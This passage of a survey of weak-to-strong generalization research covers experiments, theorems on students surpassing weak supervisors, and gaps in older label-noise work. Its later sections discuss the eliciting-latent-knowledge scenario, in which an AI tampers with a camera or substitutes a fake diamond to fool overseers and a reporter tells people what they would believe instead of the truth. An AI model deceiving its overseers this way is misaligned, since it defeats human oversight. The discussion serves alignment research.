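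| Extra training on ARC, but no selection | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The full method did best throughout, but on SciQ the extra training on ARC by itself produced about three-quarters of the gain over naive finetuning. Selection mattered more on CosmosQA. The adjustment towards similar questions, a standard technique in semi-supervised learning, needed no true labels and did about as well as the confidence loss.

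The confidence loss was also less reliable with a weaker supervisor. When GPT-2 supervised the same student on BoolQ, the student's accuracy was 62.2 per cent, below GPT-2's 64.9, for a PGR of −0.11. The method can therefore fail even when the gap between the models is large.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small network to estimate the probability that a teacher's answer is correct, based on the teacher's internal activations as it finishes the answer. They train this network on questions with known answers, apply it to new questions, and keep the weak labels with the highest scores. In the table, each student trained on the same number of examples, and the general-knowledge scores are averages over five benchmarks.

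| Student's accuracy (per cent) | Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 73.8 | 79.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7 | 86.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1 | 85.7 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Labels two teachers agreed on | 76.7 | 85.1 | – | – |
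| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

Filtering by the teacher's confidence made little difference in most of these cases, which agrees with the 2023 result. The trust scores helped much more with the OLMo2 models on general knowledge, where they recovered 96 per cent of the improvement from true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure this recovery starting from the untrained student's accuracy, so it is not the PGR. The two measures differ greatly for the Qwen3 models on general knowledge, where the teacher scored only 52.6 per cent, so even randomly chosen weak labels would give a PGR of 0.97.

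On chess, the Qwen3 student did better when trained on trusted labels than on true labels. The teacher solved only 6.9 per cent of the test puzzles, yet about 95 per cent of the labels that passed the filter were correct, partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the teacher's moves on these puzzles with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6 per cent. The advantage over training on true labels therefore came mainly from the choice of puzzles. Using each trained student as the next teacher, and filtering again at every step, raised the final score to 48.2 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a similar chain without the filter.

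Both methods depend on judgements of reliability carrying over to new tasks. The classifier that Lang, Huang and Li trained on ARC scored 89 at recognising which SciQ questions the strong model could answer, where guessing would score 50. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 48. Uzunoğlu and colleagues similarly found that trust scores became less reliable when the form of the answer changed, for example from multiple choice to chess moves.

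## Newer proofs that extend the older results to pretrained students

Wei and colleagues' expansion theorem can explain how a student corrects mistakes that follow a pattern, but only if training rewards the student for consistency, which naive finetuning does not do. Since 2024, several groups have tried to prove when a student can outperform its teacher without that reward. Most represent pretraining as a fixed set of features and finetuning as a simple model fitted to those features.

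### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues label reviews with rules based on the words "incredible" and "horrible", then train a student on those labels. They call it pseudolabel correction when the student corrects the rules' mistakes, and coverage expansion when it performs well on reviews the rules left unlabelled. The earlier bound by Fu and colleagues is too loose to show pseudolabel correction. It cannot show coverage expansion either, because it counts every unlabelled review as a mistake, even though a student that guessed would get half of them right.

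The new theorem concerns the covered reviews of one class, of which the rules mislabel a share α. Two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. Suppose the student is right on some share of the correctly labelled reviews. Expansion means that the neighbours of those reviews include at least c times that share of the mislabelled reviews. A student that classifies neighbours the same way is then right on those mislabelled reviews too.

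With two classes, every disagreement with the rules is either a correction or a new mistake. If b is the share of mislabelled reviews that the student gets right, then

student's error = disagreement with the rules + α(1 − 2b)

A student that disagrees with the rules rarely enough must be right on at least three-quarters of the correctly labelled reviews, so b is at least 3c/4. Lang and colleagues' bound is

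student's error ≤ disagreement with the rules + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × u

where u is the share of reviews that the student classifies differently from some neighbour. A student that copied the rules exactly would get none of the mislabelled reviews right. If expansion holds, it can do this only by treating many neighbours differently, which makes u large.

Few real classifiers give the same label to every paraphrase of a review, so Lang and colleagues prove a second version for students that give most reviews the same label as most of those reviews' neighbours. This version requires a slightly stronger form of expansion, but it fits ordinary finetuning much better than the older theorems do.

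They tested the theory on IMDb reviews, with a linear classifier on SentenceBERT features as the student. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules' error (per cent) | 11 | 33 |
| Student's disagreement with the rules (per cent) | 12 | 29 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error (per cent) | 5 | 37 |
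| Student's error (per cent) | 4 | 35 |
| Bound on uncovered reviews (per cent) | 37 | 33 |
| Student's error on uncovered reviews (per cent) | 16 | 29 |

The theory correctly predicted an improvement on negative reviews. It did not predict one on positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rules. The overall gain was small. If the two classes were equally common among the covered reviews, the error would fall from 22 per cent to 19.5 per cent. The bound of 5 per cent comes from a tighter version of the theorem, while the formula above gives 9 per cent.

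The measured values of c are also uncertain. Finding the set of reviews that expands least is intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained students on different samples and took the lowest value they found. A set that expands less may exist, in which case their c is too high. They also generated only some of each review's possible paraphrases, which makes c too low. Still, earlier work rarely tried to measure expansion on real data. Lang and colleagues could measure it because their theorem requires expansion only for sets of reviews that some possible student would get right or wrong.

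For uncovered reviews, a perfectly consistent student satisfies

student's error ≤ (disagreement on covered reviews − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]

unless the error is already below a small threshold. This requires the uncovered reviews to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled reviews and the mislabelled ones. With c equal to 1, the formula is Angluin and Laird's identity for random noise, solved for the true error. Blum and Mitchell's independent views also give c equal to 1, so the new theorem includes their co-training result as a special case.

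### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024) study tasks where the answer is a number, such as a film's average rating. The student keeps its pretrained features and learns a function of them, and its error is the average squared difference from the truth. They assume that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. They also assume that this set contains the truth and that training finds the member closest to the teacher's predictions.

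Let t, s and y be the teacher's prediction, the student's prediction and the true value, and let E stand for an average over all examples. Now move the student's predictions a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth. Because the set is convex, the result is still in it. The student was already as close to the teacher as possible, so the move cannot bring it closer:

E(t − s)² − 2λE[(t − s)(y − s)] + λ²E(y − s)² ≥ E(t − s)²

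Dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero shows that E[(t − s)(y − s)] cannot be positive. The teacher's error is

E(t − y)² = E(t − s)² + E(s − y)² − 2E[(t − s)(y − s)]

and the last term can only add to the right-hand side. Therefore

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement, or misfit, is 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.16. It is exactly 0.16 when the student can learn any linear function of its features. In that case, the student's features can express 0.16 of the teacher's error but not the other 0.09, so the student reproduces only the 0.16. The effect of a stronger student is therefore hard to predict, because richer features make it more likely that the student can express the truth but may also let it express more of the teacher's errors.

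The guarantee weakens if the student cannot represent the true function exactly. If the best linear function of its features has an error of 0.01, the student's error could be as high as 0.22 instead of 0.16, because the student may disagree with the teacher on things the teacher got right and the student cannot represent. Charikar and colleagues tested an extreme case by having the better model teach the worse one, and the misfit matched the loss in accuracy.

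If the set of functions the student can learn isn't convex, the student can do much worse than its teacher. For example, a student might be able to learn only the truth or one other function, with the teacher's predictions on a straight line between them, 0.5 from the truth and 0.3 from the other function. The student learns the other function because it is closer to the teacher's predictions, so its squared error is 0.8², or 0.64, while the teacher's is 0.5², or 0.25. The set is convex if the student trains only a final linear layer, but usually not if it trains the whole network. In small experiments, Charikar and colleagues made the set non-convex by adding a nonlinear function after the last layer, and the gain still matched the misfit.

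A finite number of weak labels, n, adds error terms that shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. These terms were not negligible when Charikar and colleagues used small transformers to teach a larger pretrained one to predict properties of molecules. The gain roughly followed the misfit, but the best student on one data set had an error of 1.07, above the maximum of 0.90 allowed by the simple inequality. They suggest choosing the weak teacher with the lowest error after subtracting the misfit. This method worked on that data set but not on all three. It also requires true labels to measure each teacher's error, and a developer who had those could test the students directly.

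Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy. Their theorem assumes that the student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that depends on which comes first. The student's probabilities must come first, whereas ordinary training puts the teacher's first. The student must also average the outputs of many classifiers, because the set of single logistic classifiers is not convex. The theorem therefore does not cover the naive finetuning of 2023.

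A student can also have a lower cross-entropy than its teacher without being more accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of lukewarm reviews are positive, and the teacher gives each one a 0.9 probability of being positive while the student gives 0.6. The student's cross-entropy is 0.67 and the teacher's is 0.98, but both classify every lukewarm review as positive, so they are equally accurate on these reviews. The student is better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are closer to the actual frequencies.

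### Different features and random-looking errors

The misfit inequality does not depend on why the teacher makes mistakes. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, consider a teacher that is capable of the task but learned it from noisy labels. They treat finetuning as linear regression on pretrained features. Let the teacher's relevant features have d_w dimensions and the student's d_s, with an overlap of d_o. If the teacher learned from n noisy labels and the student from N weak ones, the teacher's error is proportional to d_w/n and the student's to

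d_o/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)/n

The student inherits the teacher's error in the overlap and averages away most of the rest. For example, suppose d_w = 100, d_s = 20, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000. With an overlap of 5, the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.005, in units of the label noise. If the teacher's features include all of the student's, the overlap is 20 and the student's error is about 0.02. More weak labels would hardly reduce the student's error in either case, because the first term does not depend on N.

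Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's make. The teacher might use the car's complicated overall design, while the student uses the logo. If the two sets of features are nearly unrelated, the teacher's mistakes about design act like random noise for the student. Blum and Mitchell needed two separate sources of information for this, but here two pretrained models extract different features from the same photograph. The formula also fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain less from supervisors similar to themselves.

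However, the formula covers only errors caused by noise in the teacher's own training labels. Errors caused by the teacher's limited ability belong to a separate term, which Dong and colleagues assume is small. These errors matter most when the teacher is much weaker than the student.

### Students that could copy the teacher

A student can outperform its teacher even if its features include all of the teacher's. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves this for linear classifiers with Gaussian features and far more features than examples. Teacher and student each use the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly. In benign overfitting, a model fits all its training labels, including wrong ones, and still does well on new examples.

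In their main result, the teacher is barely better than guessing, yet the student's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the problem grows. This is possible because the direction that determines the true label stands out more in the student's features than in the teacher's. The student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

where λ is the ratio of true signal to everything else in its score. A ratio of 1 gives 75 per cent accuracy, and a ratio of 10 gives 97 per cent.

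Whether λ grows or shrinks depends on the number of weak labels. In one setting that satisfies the theorem, a teacher trained on n true labels must supply more than about n^1.1 weak ones. If n is 1,000, that is about 2,000 weak labels for a student with a billion features, though the theorem describes the limit of very large n, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. With fewer weak labels, the student is no better than guessing. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start copying the teacher once the weak labels far outnumber the features. Because their theorem requires the teacher's features to be worse than the student's, it also implies that the strong model could not achieve this improvement by learning from its own labels.

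Pretraining is not always necessary for a student to outperform its teacher. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, analyse two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. The student has many more features than the teacher, but they are no better. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the gain depends on stopping the student's training before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. This resembles the early-learning phase in experiments on noisy labels.

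Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the gain is limited. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a student can reach this limit, where its error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. The proof covers a particular kind of target and assumes that the features behave like Gaussian ones. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

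*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* similarly finds that, in a model with a penalty on large weights, weak-to-strong training can change the rate at which test error falls. This is more optimistic than earlier work by Ildiz and colleagues (2024), which, according to Dong and colleagues, found limits to how far such training can improve the scaling of error with data.

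A student can outperform its teacher without being larger. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows this for a student with the same features and training rule as its teacher, no penalty on its weights and no early stopping, provided it is trained on too few weak labels to reconstruct the teacher completely. Wu, Yang and Sun's theorem about repeated self-training relies on a similar effect. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student trains for fewer steps than its teacher, which filters out some of the teacher's noise. "Strong" in this theory may therefore mean only that the student ends up more accurate.

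### When naive finetuning fails

Somerstep and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. They treat the problem as transferring a hidden concept from the weak model to the strong one, and in their framework a student that simply finetunes on weak labels estimates the target poorly. Wu and Sahai present their theorem as a case where such finetuning succeeds.

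The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If nothing prevents the student from copying the teacher exactly, the disagreement in the misfit inequality is zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. Each positive theorem includes something that prevents exact copying, usually an idea from older work.

| Theorem | What prevents exact copying | Older idea |
|---|---|---|
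| Lang and colleagues | The student treats neighbours alike | Expansion |
| Charikar and colleagues | The student cannot express some of the errors | Limited capacity |
| Dong and colleagues | Errors outside the shared features look random | Independent views |
| Wu and Sahai | There are far fewer weak labels than features | Benign overfitting |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Training stops early | Early learning and regularization |

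The newer theorems add a direct comparison between the teacher's features and the student's. Theorems about random label noise relate the student's error to the number of wrong labels, whereas those of Charikar, Dong and their colleagues can be used to identify which of a given teacher's errors a given student will keep.

These proofs assume that the student's features stay fixed, or nearly so. In full finetuning the features can change, and the student may learn to express errors that it could not express at first. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a student that learns its own features from a weaker model's labels, but the student is only a two-layer convolutional network.

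## Which findings of 2023 the older results foresaw

Lang, Charikar, Dong and the other theorists of weak-to-strong learning already knew the results of the 2023 experiments, so their theorems can explain the findings but did not predict them. Only work from before December 2023 could have predicted them, and resemblances between that work and the findings are easy to find in hindsight.

We count a 2023 finding as foreseen if an older result gives the direction of the effect under conditions that the experiment met. It was partly foreseen if the experiment did not meet an important condition, or if the older result covers only some of the cases. It was not foreseen if the nearest results don't cover the case or suggest the opposite. We ignore the size of the effect because hardly any older result would let us calculate a PGR.

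| Finding in 2023 | Closest earlier result | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Students beat their teachers | BERT, trained only on weak labels, beat the BM25 search formula (2019) | Partly |
| Random errors do little harm, imitable ones do a lot | Errors cancel when they are random, but not where most labels on an item are wrong (Angluin and Laird, 1988) | Yes |
| Training longer copies more errors | Accuracy peaks before a network memorises its wrong labels (Arpit and colleagues, 2017) | Partly |
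| Trusting one's own predictions helps | Mixing given labels with the network's own predictions helps (Reed and colleagues, 2014) | Yes |
| Intermediate model sizes sometimes help | Gradual self-training helps on drifting data (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) | No |
| Larger students copy fewer errors | Larger networks tolerate more random errors (Rolnick and colleagues, 2017) | No |
| Noise-robust losses do not help | Such losses raise accuracy under random errors (Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) | No |
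| Reward modelling recovers little | None | No |

### Findings about the labels

The oldest result, Angluin and Laird's theorem, is also the clearest match. It assumes that labels are flipped at random, which is exactly what Burns and colleagues did, and it shows why the errors did so little harm. The linear classifiers in that experiment learned from 13,000 weak labels. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, the theorem's factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² is 6.25, so 13,000 noisy labels are worth roughly 2,100 clean ones. At 40 per cent, they would be worth only about 500.

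The other half of the finding also follows from older theory, since an exact copy of the supervisor fits imitable errors best. (Agreement still fell slightly short of 100 per cent, probably because the data were finite and training lightly penalized large weights.)

Reed and colleagues' bootstrapping foreshadowed the benefit of the confidence loss, which depends on the student's predictions becoming better than the labels before training starts to reinforce those predictions. Large students generally met that condition on language tasks, but small ones did not. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) describes a more drastic version for labels from sources such as linguistic rules. It uses the weak labels only to initialise the model and then discards them, on the grounds that further training on them would make the noise problem worse. The student then learns only from a teacher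 model's pseudo-labels.

However, this success is less impressive than it looks, because most of the other older methods failed in 2023. Someone who expected all of them to work would have been wrong far more often than right.

The failure of generalized cross-entropy went against the older evidence. Noise-tolerant losses had clearly helped when labels were flipped at random, and giving less weight to labels that the student predicts are unlikely should have helped when the student is more capable than its supervisor.

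In hindsight, the failure isn't very surprising. If a student can copy a fixed set of labels exactly, doing so gives the lowest possible loss under cross-entropy, mean absolute error and any loss between them, so unlimited training would end with the same copy whichever of these was used. But the students of 2023 stopped training well before that point, so a more tolerant loss could still have helped them. Wei, Zhu and colleagues had warned in 2021 that methods performed differently on human errors than on artificial ones, but they did not predict that there would be no gain at all.

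It is harder to judge whether the older results predicted the main finding, that students beat their teachers. The 2019 BERT study had a pretrained student and no true labels, so it met both conditions that Burns and colleagues use to distinguish their work from earlier student-teacher studies. However, its labels did not come from a smaller version of the student. Models in the GPT-4 family share the same general architecture and pretraining dataset, so a large one might well have made most of the same errors as a small one, and the work on search did not settle whether it would.

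Students in earlier work had not always outperformed their teachers. Ratner and colleagues' model for finding married couples did worse than the rules that trained it. The older results therefore made it likely that some pretrained students would outperform weaker teachers, but not that nearly all would. Burns and colleagues write that it is "not obvious why this should happen at all".

### Overfitting within a single pass

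Arpit and colleagues' networks lost accuracy because they memorised wrong labels that they saw repeatedly. That can't have happened in reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues' 2023 students saw each comparison only once. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for the other tasks, since the students made two passes over the data for language tasks and five for chess.

Stanton and colleagues' work from 2021 is a closer precedent. Their student lost its advantage in accuracy as they gave it more images labelled by its teacher. Within a single pass through the data, training for longer means seeing more labels. The reward models trained on batches of 220 comparisons, so a student had seen 22,000 after 100 steps and 44,000 after 200. If we treat Stanton and colleagues' results as a learning curve, we would correctly expect the student's advantage to shrink with longer training, even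 without any memorisation.

The earlier experiment still lacked two conditions of the 2023 work, because its student started from random weights and had the same architecture as its teacher. The matching architecture matters because, in 2023, accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When the gap was small, accuracy typically rose throughout training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes a similar rise and fall in a simplified setting with abundant data, where the student corrects labels early on and overtraining can then make the student worse, but that analysis dates from 2025.

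### Findings about the size of the student

Larger students overfitted more and yet copied fewer errors, which is possible because overfitting is measured from a student's own best point. For example, if a small student repeats 80 per cent of its supervisor's errors throughout training, while a large one repeats 50 per cent at its best point and 60 per cent at the end, the large student has worsened by 10 percentage points but still copies fewer errors than the small one.

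Considering capacity alone, one would expect the opposite trend, because a larger network can represent more of its teacher's mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues had found that larger networks were more robust to label errors, but they tested mostly random errors, which have no pattern for the extra capacity to learn. So no older result showed which trend to expect when the errors came from a smaller model.

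The finding may be partly an artefact of tasks with only two classes, where a more accurate student automatically shares fewer of its supervisor's errors. Two models of similar size would also probably share more mistakes than two of very different sizes, even if both had learned from true labels.

Chess is a useful check because each puzzle has many possible wrong moves. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors there too, even though the students' accuracy hardly changed with size when the supervisors were smallest. Greater accuracy therefore can't fully explain the drop in agreement. But the chess figure also includes puzzles that the supervisor solved, so it doesn't establish that larger students copied fewer errors.

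Using intermediate model sizes resembles gradual self-training, but the resemblance is not enough to say that the older work foresaw the benefit, because gradual self-training deals with drifting data and the chess puzzles did not drift. Alignment researchers had proposed bootstrapping, but had no experiments to show that it would work. Some of the gain on chess may have come from extra puzzles. Each step of the chain used a new set of 50,000, so a three-step chain used three times as many as direct training.

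No older study in this literature gives a reason to expect reward modelling to recover so little, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast with language tasks among their open questions. When they combined extra training on the text of the conversations with early stopping based on true labels, PGR rose to about 30 to 40 per cent, close to what they had seen on language and chess. Overfitting and a poor initial representation of the task therefore account for much of the shortfall, which may not be specific to preferences.

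### A special case or a different problem?

Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning "a special type of weakly supervised learning" and expect many methods from neighbouring fields to carry over. They also describe it as a particularly hard case of removing bias from training data, in which nobody knows what the bias is. OpenAI announced the work as "a new research direction for superalignment", its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The research direction could be new even if every mechanism involved were already known.

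Later theory gives the special-case reading some support. Lang and colleagues prove theorems that apply to both hand-written rules and weak models, and they also recover Blum and Mitchell's co-training result.

The argument that this is a different problem rests on what the student knows before it sees any labels. Burns and colleagues gave their largest models an instruction and five examples labelled by the weak model, with no finetuning. Averaged over seven language tasks, this did about as well as naive finetuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, far too little to teach a model what makes an answer to a science question correct, so the students must have been able to do most of the task already.

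In the chess experiments, the pretrained models had seen many games and could solve some puzzles without finetuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after finetuning than before. A student that starts from random weights has no such ability to lose, and PGR was not designed to detect the loss. For example, suppose a supervisor solves 20 per cent of puzzles, the student 40 before finetuning and 30 after, and the strong ceiling 60. The PGR is 0.25, which looks like a modest success, although training on the weak labels lowered the student's accuracy by ten percentage points.

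Finetuning on weak labels can also make the right answer easier to extract from a student's features, an improvement that the student's own answers don't fully show. On a group of language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels averaged 72 per cent accuracy using the pretrained model's features, and 78 per cent using the features of the same model after it was finetuned on weak labels. Full finetuning on true labels reached 82 per cent. Burns and colleagues point to a similar earlier finding by Kirichenko and colleagues about models trained on misleading cues.

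*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for pretraining. It analyses a target with no linear or quadratic trend for training to follow. With limited data, a student that starts from random weights makes no progress on this target, even with true labels, but a student that starts close enough to the right direction can beat its supervisor. However, Yao, Wang and colleagues chose such targets to represent tasks that a network can't learn from scratch, so the need for pretraining is almost an assumption of the analysis.

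Students were also trained from 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, both open language models. The training data concerned which chatbot answers are more helpful or harmless, and the supervisors had about a billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did, though accuracy eventually levelled off.

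This is good evidence that pretraining matters for language models, but a checkpoint from the start of pretraining would probably do badly even with true labels, and if so it is not yet a strong student. In one comparison, the accuracy of a linear classifier on each checkpoint's features explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the students' accuracy. The students were also linear classifiers on frozen features, so this may mean little more than that students did well when their features allowed high accuracy. Yao and colleagues accept that students can beat their teachers without pretraining in some theoretical settings. Dehghani and colleagues' search model had already done so in practice, learning its word vectors from the output of its teacher, BM25.

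The two readings are partly compatible. Pretraining could play the same role for a language model that unlabelled data play in co-training, with the weak labels only identifying a task that the student can already do. If so, the special-case reading is right about what the labels contribute. But the older theories describe students by their capacity or their features, and give no way to determine which tasks a particular pretrained model can already do. That is probably why they predicted the findings about label errors much better than those about model size and reward modelling.

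Demski (2025), in an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, doubts that the effect will last as the gap between the models grows. A strong enough student could represent its teacher exactly, and with enough labels should learn to imitate it. He notes that the student may have to be much stronger than the teacher before this happens, just as emulating an old games console takes a computer far more powerful than the console. He also thinks the effect depends on good examples of the desired behaviour in the pretraining data.

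The 2023 results don't yet show that kind of imitation. PGR on chess fell as students grew, but so did the students' agreement with their supervisors, so the fall in PGR doesn't seem to be the start of it. This doesn't refute Demski, because his argument is about a limit that the experiments may not have come near.

Demski's remedy is to treat each weak label as limited evidence and to cap the total influence of all of them. Suppose the first label doubles the odds that copying the teacher is right, the second multiplies them by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root, and so on. However many labels follow, the odds at most quadruple, so a student that starts at odds of 1 to 9 never gets beyond 4 to 9. Demski says he has not worked out the formal details. The 2021 method that discards its weak labels after initialisation already limits their influence, though much more crudely.

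## Questions that research on imperfect labels did not ask

Demski's warning is about students far more capable than their teachers. Earlier research on imperfect labels rarely considered such students, because it dealt mostly with things people can judge, such as film reviews, photographs and web pages. Its methods therefore rely on several conditions that may not hold when people supervise systems more capable than they are.

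### True labels for checking the student

Nearly all the older methods need some clean labels, if only to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Researchers in weak supervision disagreed about whether to use fifty clean labels for tuning or for training, but they assumed they could get them. If nobody can tell whether a long program is safe, there may be no clean labels for either purpose.

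Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development. They held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks to avoid favouring methods that happened to suit the tests. This makes their results more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that developers without true labels would have picked the confidence loss from a dozen candidates. They suggest looking for signs of success that need no labels, such as consistent answers to related questions, but a student that had consistently learned the wrong task would also pass that test.

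Choosing a supervisor is also harder without true labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one because, as in the theorems about misfit, the student keeps only the errors it can represent. Suppose one supervisor mislabels 20 per cent of reviews and another 25 per cent, but the student can represent all of the first one's errors and only two-fifths of the second one's. The student would have an error rate of about 20 per cent after learning from the first and 10 per cent after learning from the second. Knowing how much the supervisors' errors overlap is not enough to choose between them, since the same overlaps are compatible with a range of student errors.

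### Better labels at a higher price

When labels were too noisy, researchers could usually pay for better ones. On CIFAR-10, a majority vote of three workers was wrong half as often as a single worker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces a student's main limits to the weak model and the training objective, so a better supervisor is an obvious remedy. But if a question is too hard for anyone to answer, hiring more annotators may not help.

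One response, scalable oversight, is to have other models help people, for example by criticizing an answer or breaking a problem into smaller parts. These methods typically need problems that can be divided or answers that are easier to check than to produce. Another is to label only the easy cases, where people are reliable, and hope that the student generalizes to the hard ones.

Burns and colleagues tested whether correct labels for easy cases help with harder ones, using chess puzzles with difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve them online. They finetuned models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. The models then solved more puzzles overall than before, and often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than before finetuning, or slightly worse. Correct labels for easy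 puzzles therefore helped with somewhat harder ones, but not with the hardest, where people would most need the help.

### Errors that average out

According to *DC-W2S* (2026), traditional ways of combining labels, such as Dawid and Skene's method and Snorkel, remove noise from conflicting signals. If five annotators each mislabel 30 per cent of reviews, their majority vote is wrong on only 16 per cent when their errors are independent, but on 30 per cent when they all mislabel the same reviews. In the second case the annotators never disagree, so the errors can't be found by looking for conflicting labels.

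Human annotators share some mistakes even on easy tasks, as the mislabelled pine trees and shrews in CIFAR-100 showed. Shared mistakes could be much more common on questions beyond everyone's expertise. Language models tend to share errors too, so adding them as annotators may not make the errors much more independent.

Some older research did address systematic errors. The theory of malicious noise allows an adversary to choose the errors, but it mainly establishes how little of this noise a learner can tolerate. Research on biased data offers more practical methods, but Burns and colleagues note that most of them assume the bias is already known, such as poor performance on a particular minority group. A few methods look for unknown biases, for example by finding groups of examples with a high loss and retraining on them. But when only weak labels are available, a high loss may mean that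 the student is right and the label is wrong, in which case retraining would teach the student the label's error.

### A student that can predict the labeller

In the older experiments, a student could learn about its teacher's mistakes only from the labels. A language model trained on human writing can already predict much of what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may not need many labels to start imitating them.

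*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system that operates the vault predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. That sequence might stop a thief, but it might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense know which of these will happen. The paper therefore considers adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

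People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different reporters would do well on those. A direct translator puts the system's understanding into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

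Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong. The direct translator disagrees with ten labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the human simulator. This is the familiar problem of students copying systematic errors. But perfect labels don't solve it, because both reporters then fit every label and training might produce either. In most of the older theory, a student that fitted enough correct labels would also be right about new examples, because they came from the same source as the training data. That assumption fails here, because the new questions are ones people can't judge.

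Christiano and colleagues consider extra cameras and more careful evaluators sensible, but expect that sufficiently sophisticated plans could still fool both. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. This standard is demanding, and their argument does not show how likely ordinary training is to produce a human simulator.

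The Alignment Research Center invited other researchers to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could observe, so they should vary less than a direct translator's. However, a reporter could make its answers vary without making them more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

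Burns and colleagues call a related weakness of their experiment "imitation saliency". Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, but the strong models of 2023 had not learned to imitate small language models in pretraining. This may be one reason larger students copied fewer errors, and may have made the results look better than they would with human supervisors. In their closest test of this, they stated the supervisor's label in every question, which removed nearly all of the student's gain.

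### Knowledge that people have already written down

Most of the older benchmarks took their correct answers from people, so a student could at best learn what people already knew. This is also largely true of the 2023 experiments. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions similar to the simple science questions in their tests, a problem they call "pretraining leakage".

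A superhuman ability might instead come from reinforcement learning and never appear in anything a person wrote. If weak labels work by pointing to answers the student has already seen, they may be much less effective at bringing out such an ability. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, which would make the good results from five-example prompts an especially unreliable guide to the future.

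The AlexNet experiment avoided leakage, but its classes were ordinary objects that people can recognise, so it did not test superhuman knowledge.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea that a student can learn more than its teacher has learned. It analyses a simple nonlinear model in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and uses its own broader pretraining to learn harder features that the teacher cannot capture. The gain depends on that pretraining being relevant to the task, which nobody can yet be sure of for the tasks that matter most.

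### Rare and severe failures

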